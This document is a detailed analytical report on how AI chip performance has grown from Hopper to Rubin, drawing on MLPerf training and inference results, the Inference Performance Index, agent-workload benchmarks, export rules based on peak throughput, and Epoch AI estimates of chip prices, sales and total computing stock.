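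The latest round, version 6.1 of November 2026, was the first with Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) gives these gains per GPU over the GB300, with equal numbers of chips:

| Benchmark | Type of model | GPUs | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0× |
| gpt-oss 20B | Mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense language model | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning of a language model | 72 | 1.5× |
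| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | 128 | 1.4× |

The geometric mean is about 1.6, which happens to equal the ratio of the dense FP16 peaks. The other ratios are all higher: 2.3 for FP4, 3.5 for FP8, and 2.4 to 2.75 for memory bandwidth. No benchmark reached even the FP4 ratio. The largest speedup was for DeepSeek-V3, where training time fell from 8.03 to 4.14 minutes.

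Earlier comparisons show that speed can increase by more or less than peak throughput does. The table gives ratios of dense peak throughput, using NVIDIA's figures for the GB200.

| Newer and older GPU | Measured gain | FP16 peak | FP8 peak | Shortest format of each | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and Hopper | 3× (Llama 3.1 405B) | 2.5× | 2.5× | 5.1× | 1.7–2.4× |
| GB300 and GB200 | up to 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.5× | 1.0× |
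| Rubin and GB300 | 1.4–2.0× | 1.6× | 3.5× | 2.3× | 2.4–2.75× |

The figure of 1.6 for the GB300 comes from NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* and is larger than the increase in any of the listed peaks. NVIDIA attributes the gain to a larger power budget and about 50% more memory. With more memory, developers can avoid recomputation and divide the model among fewer chips, which then spend less time exchanging data. The B300 also computes exponentials twice as fast. Attention uses these heavily, but the tensor peaks do not measure them.

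Programmers had had more than a year to tune software for Blackwell but little time to tune it for Rubin, which complicates the comparison. NVIDIA has already reported shorter training times for three of the seven benchmarks, in reruns with newer software outside the official results. Its sales material projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200, a fourfold gain per GPU. Multiplying the best gains in the last two rows of the table gives only 3.2, but the projection is for a model with 10 trillion parameters, much larger than any in MLPerf.

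The size of the system also affects efficiency. Koparkar reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the time for DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of 97 per cent. On Llama 3.1 405B in 2025, NVIDIA's scaling efficiency was 85 per cent when it went from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell GPUs. These losses come partly from communication, but larger systems also tend to use larger batches and may need more training data to reach the same accuracy. MLPerf runs last only minutes, so they provide almost no evidence about failures over weeks of training.

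Multiplying the largest gain in each of the three rows gives a 9.6-fold increase in training speed from Hopper to Rubin. This estimate is generous because no single benchmark produced all three gains. Over the same generations, the dense FP16 peak rose 4.0-fold, while the highest dense peak in any floating-point format rose 17.7-fold, from 1,979 teraFLOPS in FP8 to 35,000 in FP4. The increase in training speed is little more than half the increase in the highest peak, even though it includes gains from better software.

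## What inference benchmarks show that peak figures miss

Between Hopper and Rubin, training speed rose by less than the highest peak figure did, but inference benchmarks often show performance rising by more than the peak. In long, multi-step AI agent sessions, newer systems outperform older ones by factors of ten to fifty, although their peaks differ by a factor of two to eight. Most of the difference comes from memory, software and the links between chips, which peak figures don't measure.

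### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip runs all the tokens of the prompt through the model together. It keeps some intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, so the attention layers can refer back to the text without processing it again. In decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the chip must read the weights from memory again for every token.

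Prefill resembles training. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip can use each weight 8,000 times, and arithmetic sets the pace. Decoding for a single user needs each weight only once per token. If a weight takes up one byte and requires two operations, the roofline model limits an H100 to

3.35 trillion bytes/s × 2 operations per byte = 6.7 teraFLOPS

which is 0.3 per cent of its dense FP8 peak of 1,979.

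Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates both phases for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. The prompts have 8,000 tokens and the answers 1,000. For B users served together on ideal hardware, the times in milliseconds are:

| Phase | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decoding | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

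With 100 users, prefill takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of data movement. Decoding takes 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of data movement. The rack spends 868 of those 918 milliseconds reading 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times, which takes just as long for one user as for 100.

Operators can overlap the two phases, a technique called chunked prefill. While decoding keeps the memory busy, the idle arithmetic units work on the next users' prompts. A batch of B users then takes either 1.5 × B milliseconds (all the arithmetic) or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds (all the data movement), whichever is longer. The two times are equal at 869 users. Adding users raises the rack's output up to that point, after which output stays at about 667,000 tokens per second and each user's answer takes longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover comes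 at only 130 users, because the arithmetic in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Real systems run slower than peak figures imply. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that the chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also reflects the time GPUs spend exchanging data. The fixed delay alone limits a user to 200 decoding steps per second, whatever the chip's peak.

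Prompt length matters more than any of these corrections. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, running the same model, could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000-token prompts.

### Serving many users at once

An invented example shows what batching gains and costs on a single chip. Suppose that a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and that every user's KV cache takes up 0.25 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights, 32 users and a little working space. The H200 has the same arithmetic units but 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so it has room for 272 users. For each step of decoding, the chip reads the weights once and every user's cache once:

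| Chip | Users | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| H100 | 8 | 47 | 372 | 2.6% |
| H100 | 32 | 43 | 1,374 | 9.7% |
| H200 | 272 | 35 | 9,460 | 67% |

Going from one user to 32 raises the H100's output 29-fold and slows each user by only 10 per cent. The H100 then runs out of memory while its arithmetic units are still mostly idle. The H200 produces almost seven times as much with exactly the same peak throughput. (The example ignores prefill and all delays, so real figures would be lower.)

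Measurements on Rubin show a steeper trade-off. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, has a new test called MLPerf Endpoints that reports results over a range of loads. The first and last rows below come from Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), and the middle row from NVIDIA (2026). The set-ups may not be identical, so the table is only a rough guide to the shape of the curve.

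| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Total divided by requests | Wait for first token (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | 4.7 |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 |

The last column shows the longest wait among the fastest 90 per cent of requests. From the second row to the third, requests rise by half, but total output rises by only 18 per cent and the wait nearly doubles. A supplier can quote 48,929 tokens per second, but few people would use a chat service that took nine seconds to begin its reply.

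Goodput is the number of requests per second that meet every target for waiting time and speed. If the system accepts more requests than it can finish on time, goodput can fall while total output rises. Which chip performs better can also depend on the target. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's chip was slightly ahead overall, while NVIDIA's produced its first token sooner.

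### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI proposed the Inference Performance Index to replace FLOP/s as a measure of how much inference a chip can do (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how much output each chip could deliver on a fixed set of agent workloads. Scores are in GB300-equivalents, so a chip that scores 0.5 has half the capacity of one GB300.

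According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 scores roughly 25 times as high as an H100 on the index, although its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. Peak throughput therefore understates the newer chip's advantage by a factor of about ten. Replacing 1,000 H100s would take 400 GB300s based on peak FLOP/s, but only 40 based on the index.

Bandwidth alone cannot explain the gap, because it rose only 2.4-fold. Memory size can explain much more of it. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a 128,000-token conversation needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache, based on Epoch AI's figures. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for caches, enough for about 31 conversations. Eight B300s have 2,300 gigabytes, which leaves 1,800, enough for about 400. The space left after loading the model therefore grew 13-fold, while total memory grew 3.6-fold.

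The links between chips also affect capacity. In the index, a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, though both use Blackwell Ultra silicon. In a rack, 72 GPUs can share one copy of the model and exchange data quickly, so each needs to hold and read fewer weights. Dividing the GB300's 25-fold advantage over an H100 by 1.9 leaves a factor of about 13 for a B300 in an eight-GPU server. The match with the cache calculation is partly luck, but it suggests a factor of this size is plausible.

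The index describes one kind of work. The gap would be much smaller for short prompts, or for a small model that leaves plenty of room on an H100. The index does not cover training, where the largest measured gains from Hopper to the GB300 multiply to only 4.8. It also reduces a whole curve of speeds and loads, like those in the Rubin table, to a single score. Because the index is a model, its scores depend on assumptions about how well software uses each chip.

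Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that, in a year, total capacity for agent workloads rose 4.6-fold, doubling about every 5.4 months, while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every 8.7 months. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit compute therefore rose by 77 per cent, as chips with more memory and faster links became a larger part of the total.

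That extra growth may not last, because some of it comes from replacing eight-GPU servers with racks, and that gain will end once most of the stock consists of racks. In Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, inference capacity for a fixed model and prompt length grew 3.4-fold a year, the same as computing capacity, even though memory bandwidth grew 4.1-fold. The estimate covered NVIDIA's Blackwell racks and did not model the links between GPUs separately. The chips and bottlenecks included in an estimate can therefore determine whether inference appears to grow faster than FLOP/s.

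### Measurements on agent workloads

The best public check on the index is InferenceX, a benchmark run by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. It reruns tests on real hardware whenever the software or configuration changes. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, each result links to the exact commands and logs that produced it, so an outsider with the same hardware can repeat the test.

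SemiAnalysis's older tests use prompts and answers of fixed length. In August 2026 the firm added AgentX, which replays recorded coding sessions. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, started from 393 of the firm's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They replaced the text but kept the lengths, pauses, repeated passages and side tasks handed to other agents. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so a system with enough cache can skip most of the prefill, but one that has had to discard the cache must redo it.

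Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, built AA-AgentPerf to count how many agents a system can serve within set limits on speed and waiting time. The benchmark's main measure is agents per megawatt. Mujtaba reports the result for NVIDIA's chips in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. IT-Online gives NVIDIA's interpretation of the InferenceX data.

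| Comparison | What it counts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H100, Epoch AI's index | Modelled capacity per chip | 25× |
| B300 and H100, AgentX with Qwen3.5 | Output per dollar | 12× |
| GB300 and Hopper, AA-AgentPerf | Agents served | 20× |
| GB300 and Hopper, InferenceX | Output per megawatt | up to 50× |

The units differ, which affects the comparison with the index. A B300 costs more to run than an H100, so a 12-fold gain per dollar means a gain of more than 12-fold per chip, compared with the factor of 13 that the index implies for that pair. A GB300 has twice the rated power of an H100, so if the 20-fold gain is per megawatt, it would be about 40-fold per chip. The index therefore does not look inflated, at least for large models. The figure of 50 is a maximum and is best read as the most favourable point on the curve.

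The index's claim about racks is less well supported. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers gave more output per dollar than racks built from the same generation of chips. The software that directs requests within a rack was a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the programs that would spread this model over many GPUs. Racks also cost more per GPU, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage per chip, but it does show that buyers cannot count on a factor of 1.9 for every model.

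The evidence for memory size is stronger, because the B300 has the same FP8 peak and bandwidth as the B200 but about 50 per cent more memory. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300's cache held about 43 million tokens and the B200's held 22 million. With 384 sessions running, the B300 read 91 per cent of the repeated input from its own fast memory. With 196 sessions, the B200 read 73 per cent from its own fast memory and nearly 20 per cent from the host computer's slower memory. The two chips still performed quite similarly per dollar over much of the range. The extra memory mainly raised the highest load the B300 could carry.

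### Rubin against the GB300

The gain from the GB300 to Rubin differs even more from the ratios of their dense peaks (2.3 in FP4 and 3.5 in FP8) and bandwidth (at most 2.75). NVIDIA reports these Endpoints results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second to each user, and the Rubin figures are provisional.

| | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
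|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 | – |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 | – |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 | 0.9 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 | 11 |
| Wait for first token (seconds) | 2.3 | 4.7 | – |

NVIDIA advertises the ratio per kilowatt. The ratio per GPU is higher because the Rubin system used about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 1.25 for the GB300.

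A chip can get such a result without being 28 times as fast. Suppose a decoding step on the older chip takes 19 milliseconds plus 1 millisecond per user. To give each user 50 tokens per second, the chip must finish a step in 20 milliseconds, so it can serve one user. A new chip that is 2.5 times as fast in every respect takes 7.6 milliseconds plus 0.4 per user, so it can serve 31 users within the same limit. At 10 tokens per second for each user, the older chip could serve 81 users and the new one 231, only 2.9 times as many.

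The GB300 in NVIDIA's comparison was close to the first of these cases, with one request per GPU. A 50-token minimum is reasonable for a coding agent, so the gain is real for a customer who needs that speed, but it does not apply to all inference. When both systems serve the same number of users, NVIDIA puts Rubin's advantage in speed per user at three to five times across three models, which is much closer to the ratio of their peak figures.

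NVIDIA's headline ratio has also varied with the test. In August 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for Rubin on recorded coding sessions, almost three times the Endpoints result for the same two generations of hardware. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that MLPerf Inference, the longer-established MLCommons suite, also included Rubin for the first time in version 6.1. AMD entered a system with up to 512 of its MI355X GPUs in that round.

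### Gains from software on the same chips

Some apparent progress in hardware comes from better software. Tests of the same system at two dates show this most clearly. In The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, NVIDIA reports that its GB300 rack ran the DeepSeek-R1 model 2.7 times as fast as in its first submission six months earlier. The hardware was the same, so its peak throughput had not changed.

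Better software can therefore matter more than a newer chip. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company used its AI system, Maxwell, to rewrite the software that serves DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On B200s, the rewritten software reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and beat every comparable published GB300 result. doubleAI sells this kind of optimisation, and another team could tune the GB300 in the same way. Still, a comparison of the two chips' best published results that week would have put the older B200 ahead.

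Several techniques contribute to such gains. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple decoding speed and raise total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Operators can also run prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips, or decide from moment to moment where each runs. Nexithon Technologies cites TaiChi, a research system that takes the second approach and achieved up to 40 per cent more goodput than the best fixed arrangements.

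Storage can have a similar effect. Nexithon Technologies also describes an eight-hour test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius served 512 coding sessions from one B300 server. With only the GPUs' own memory, 60 per cent of the prefill work repeated earlier computation. Adding a shared store of solid-state drives for old caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but the mechanism is the same one that separates the B300 from the B200.

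Comparisons between manufacturers depend even more on software. AMD's MI355X has a slightly higher FP16 peak than NVIDIA's best chip of 2025, but on AgentX with Qwen3.5, NVIDIA's hardware delivered over 20 times as much at 90 tokens per second per user when both ran the same serving program, SGLang. With AMD's own program, ATOM, the MI355X beat the GB300 per dollar over part of the range on Kimi K3. On 21 August 2026, improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead of the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

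Gains between GPU generations are hard to divide into hardware and software, even when the program is held fixed, because engineers tune it for some chips and neglect others. Quilici and colleagues attribute Hopper's weak results on Kimi K3 partly to the model's size and partly to a lack of optimisation for Hopper. A test from 2026 can therefore exaggerate how much better newer chips are, because engineers no longer tune software as much for older ones. Tests in a new chip's first months can understate its advantage, because software has not yet been tuned for it. A forecaster who multiplies a measured generational gain by a separate estimate of software progress will count some of the improvement twice.

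### Export controls based on peak throughput

The US export rules of October 2023 treated peak throughput as a measure of a chip's usefulness. They used TPP, the dense peak multiplied by the number of bits, and TPP per unit of chip area. NVIDIA responded with the H20, a version of Hopper for the Chinese market. Its dense FP8 peak of 296 teraFLOPS gives a TPP of 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400. The H20 has 85 per cent less peak throughput than the H100, but more memory (96 gigabytes) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second).

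For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the two phases give opposite rankings:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP8 peak (teraFLOPS) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Shortest time to read an 8,000-token prompt (seconds) | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Total tokens per second with 32 users | 1,374 | 1,641 |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long to process the prompt (prefill) but generates the answers (decoding) 19 per cent faster, so an operator could use it for decoding and other chips for prefill. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA sold the H20 from February 2024 until a ban in April 2025. NVIDIA told investors that the new licence requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so by then the government was no longer restricting chips on peak throughput alone.

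Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best chip was 23.6 times as powerful as the best one that companies could export without restriction, and that allowing the H200 would reduce the gap to 3.54. Both numbers match a calculation with the B300's TPP in FP4:

56,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 23.6

56,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 3.54

With the B300's FP8 figure of 36,000, the gap would be 15.2 for the H20 and 2.3 for the H200. The B300's memory bandwidth is only 2.0 times the H20's and 1.7 times the H200's. For decoding with few users, then, the old rule left a much smaller gap than 23.6. The accuracy of the 3.54 figure for the H200 depends on the load. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when serving DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few users, but ran out of memory at high loads.

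In January 2026 the US Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review of licences to sell chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits. Another chip like the H20, with low arithmetic throughput and very fast memory, would meet the TPP limit but could exceed the bandwidth limit. Neither limit covers memory size or the number of chips that a fast network can join, which account for much of the GB300's advantage in agent workloads.

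## What chip sales and prices show about total computing power

The speed of one chip does not tell a forecaster how much computing power AI developers have, because buyers also choose how many chips to buy. There are two ways to work out how much computing power manufacturers sell in a given period:

compute sold = number of chips × peak throughput per chip

compute sold = spending × peak throughput per dollar

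Throughput per dollar is often a more useful measure than throughput per chip, since chips have become more expensive as well as faster. A chip with twice the throughput at twice the price does not increase the total throughput a fixed budget can buy, although it may reduce the space and networking needed.

### Chip prices

Epoch AI has compared the GB300 with the P100, which NVIDIA launched in 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the newer chip is about 5.5 times as expensive and has roughly 200 times the performance. Throughput per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, or 49 per cent a year. Performance grew by 80 per cent a year and price by 21 per cent.

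Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* pieces prices together from press reports, analysts' estimates and executives' remarks. The table shows the price ranges for NVIDIA's chips and their throughput per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Price (thousand dollars) | Peak throughput per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10–15 | 0.65 |
| H20 | 10–15 | 0.32 |
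| H100 or H200, 2023 | 27–35 | 0.82 |
| H100 or H200, 2025 | 22–30 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 33–42 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 38–49 | 2.33 |

The H20 provides only a third of the H100's throughput per dollar. Its buyers in China had few alternatives, but this measure also understates the H20's value because it doesn't count the chip's advantage in memory.

Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on price-performance and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38. These figures make both chips look better than they are relative to NVIDIA's, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay their manufacturing partners far less than NVIDIA charges its customers. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Price-performance therefore depends on profit margins as well as engineering. If NVIDIA halved its prices, the throughput per dollar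 of its chips would double.

### Growth in throughput per dollar

Epoch AI calculates average performance per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, so chips with larger sales count for more. It measures performance as Total Processing Performance (TPP).

From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, this average grew by about 49 per cent a year after inflation (90 per cent interval: 36 to 66 per cent). At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, growth was 45 per cent a year.

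Throughput per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent mostly on H100s and H200s, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Blackwell. A trend fitted to twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation is weak evidence about the next decade. Different start and end dates also give quite different growth rates. Between the endpoints of the whole period, the average rose from 0.56 to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, or only about 40 per cent a year.

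Epoch AI had found slower growth in its 2022 study of 470 GPUs. The table gives its results beside the newer one.

| Chips | Period | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 91 GPUs with FP16 figures | 2006–2021 | FP16 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 57 top GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 26% | 3.0 years |
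| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 years |

The 2022 study counted each GPU model once, regardless of sales, and included many gaming cards. Its FP32 figures also left out tensor cores. The researchers considered 2.5 years the best estimate of the doubling time because they suspected that machine-learning developers had moved to better GPUs over time. If so, the 40 per cent growth rate would partly reflect a change in buying habits. The doubling time corresponding to that rate has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 3.1 years.

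A good part of the gap between 40 and 49 per cent seems to come from FP4. The GB300 costs about 16 per cent more than the GB200, taking the middle of each price range, yet in the newer data it has 32 per cent more throughput per dollar, so Epoch AI must be counting it as about 1.5 times as powerful. That matches the ratio of the two chips' FP4 peaks, whereas their FP8 and FP16 peaks are equal. If the GB300 had the same TPP as the GB200, it would offer less throughput per dollar than the chip it replaced, and a line fitted to the twelve quarters would rise by 40 per cent a year instead of 49.

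Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best chip's FP16 peak grew by 68.7 per cent a year. If prices rose throughout their period at the 21 per cent a year calculated from the P100 and GB300, throughput per dollar grew by about 40 per cent a year. This comparison is rough because the price trend is based on two chips and covers only half of the period, so the close agreement may be luck. Still, 40 per cent a year looks safer than 49 for a forecaster who does not want to count the move to FP4.

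### Estimating sales from company accounts

No manufacturer regularly publishes how many AI chips it sells. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter for computing hardware, which excludes most networking equipment. It then divides this revenue among chip models, using comments that executives make when they present the results, and divides each share by an estimated price. For example, NVIDIA reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At about $37,000 per GPU, that is

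$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 300,000 GPUs

The price range in the table would give anything from 260,000 to 330,000.

NVIDIA sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which complicates the division because part of the revenue pays for other components. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for GB300 racks, more than the top of Epoch AI's range for the chip. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this but did not model the server market in detail.

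Huang said that by October 2025 NVIDIA had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted each of a Blackwell GPU's two dies separately, so the second figure means three million GPUs. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Its Blackwell estimate is 15 per cent too low, which is fairly good for a method that relies on reported prices.

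The match for Hopper is weaker than it looks. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, whereas Epoch AI estimates about $126 billion from the accounts. At $25,000 each, that would be about five million GPUs. Rounding may explain some of the difference, as may revenue from servers or cheaper GPUs that the model leaves out.

An error in the estimated price of a chip also distorts the estimates of chips sold and throughput per dollar. If the true price is 10 per cent below the estimate, NVIDIA sold 11 per cent more chips than estimated for the same revenue, and throughput per dollar was 11 per cent higher. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that applied higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, which made the estimate of chips sold too low.

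The evidence is thinner for other companies. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI combines statements by Broadcom, which helps Google make them, with an estimate of production costs. Its figures for Amazon depend mainly on one disclosure by the company, and those for Huawei on outside analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent intervals that mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. For a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year, an error of that size equals about five months of growth. If the error were the same 1.5-fold every year, it would not change the estimated growth rate.

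### H100-equivalents in different formats

Epoch AI adds up chips of different speeds by converting them to H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, it divides the chip's peak dense 8-bit throughput by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips of that type. It chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for inference and, at the major AI companies, for training.

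For a long time the choice of format hardly mattered. The GB300 has dense peaks of 2,500 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 5,000 in FP8, so it equals about 2.5 H100s in both. Rubin breaks the pattern. A million Rubin GPUs are worth:

FP16: 1,000,000 × 4,000 ÷ 989 ≈ 4.0 million H100s

FP8: 1,000,000 × 17,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 8.8 million H100s

The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so a comparison in FP4 has to set the new chip's 4-bit peak against the H100's 8-bit peak. The results for one chip are:

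| Basis of comparison | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both chips | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| FP8 on both chips | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Highest TPP of each chip | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| FP4 on the new chip, FP8 on the H100 | 7.6 | 17.7 |

The last row is a fair comparison only for a developer who used FP8 on the H100 and can move all of that work to FP4. The TPP row explains why two series from Epoch AI can disagree. Epoch counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100s in its sales figures but as about 3.8 in its price-performance figures.

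Rubin will widen this disagreement. If NVIDIA sells one Rubin for every GB300 it sold before, the computing power it sells will rise 3.5-fold in 8-bit terms but only 1.6-fold in 16-bit terms. A forecaster who compares sales before and after the change will need to check whether developers can use the extra 8-bit throughput.

### Growth in sales and in the installed stock

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, so the apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

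The stock is the running total of past sales. It has grown faster than recent sales:

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of NVIDIA chips | 2019–2024 | 2.3× |
| Stock of chips from all major designers | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Stock of chips from all major designers | 2025 | 3× |
| Sales, whole year against whole year | 2024–2025 | 2.7× |
| Quarterly sales | Since 2024 | 2.5× |

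The estimate for NVIDIA alone comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, the 3.3-fold rate from its January 2026 data, and the two figures for 2025 from its study of who uses AI chips. The stock could triple while sales grew more slowly because the boom of 2023 made later additions very large compared with the small stock of earlier years. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow towards that rate, so extending the 3.3-fold trend would overstate future computing power even without any disruption to the industry.

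By early 2026 the stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At their rated power, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The data centres that house them need roughly twice as much power as the chips alone.

Not all of these chips are running, because Epoch AI counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, and operators need time to install them. If the stock triples every year and installation takes three months, the running stock equals the total from three months earlier, which is 24 per cent less than the number of H100-equivalents sold. A constant delay does not change the growth rate, but a shortage of power or buildings would lengthen the delay, and the sales data would not show it.

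Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that operators retire. This probably matters less, because the stock is growing so quickly that most of it is always fairly new. In the earlier estimate for NVIDIA, the stock of Volta chips (the V100's generation) shrank by about a quarter between 2022 and the end of 2024, but by then Volta provided only 2 per cent of NVIDIA's total.

The most serious limitation of these figures is that they all use peak throughput. They leave out utilisation, as well as the improvements in memory and networking that Li's estimate of inference capacity takes into account.

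### Spending against better value

Epoch AI's quarterly data show how much of the growth in computing power sold came from higher spending and how much from more throughput per dollar. Buyers spent about $15.5 billion on the chips in the data in the last quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion two years later, both in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore rose 3.9-fold, while throughput per dollar rose 2.6-fold, so the computing power sold rose about tenfold.

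Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total. The share due to spending is

ln 3.87 ÷ ln 10.07 ≈ 0.59

and throughput per dollar accounts for the other 41 per cent. Splitting the two years gives a less settled picture:

| Last quarter to last quarter | Spending | Throughput per dollar | Compute sold | Share due to spending | Share due to throughput per dollar |
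|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× | 71% | 29% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× | 43% | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 3.9× | 2.6× | 10.1× | 59% | 41% |

In 2024 buyers mostly bought more of the same chips, and in 2025 they moved to Blackwell. Forecasters would therefore attribute growth in computing power to spending if they looked only at 2024, but mostly to better hardware if they looked only at 2025.

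The low prices that Google and Amazon pay do not distort the result much. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 5 per cent of spending and 11 per cent of the performance. Throughput per dollar also rose 2.6-fold over the two years when counting only the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300.

The choice of peak figure for the GB300 makes a bigger difference. If the 8-bit peak replaces the FP4 peak, throughput per dollar rises 2.1-fold, compute sold rises 8.3-fold, and the share of growth due to spending increases to 64 per cent. Compute sold then grows 3.6-fold in the first year and 2.3-fold in the second, which is easier to reconcile with growth of 2.5-fold a year in H100-equivalents.

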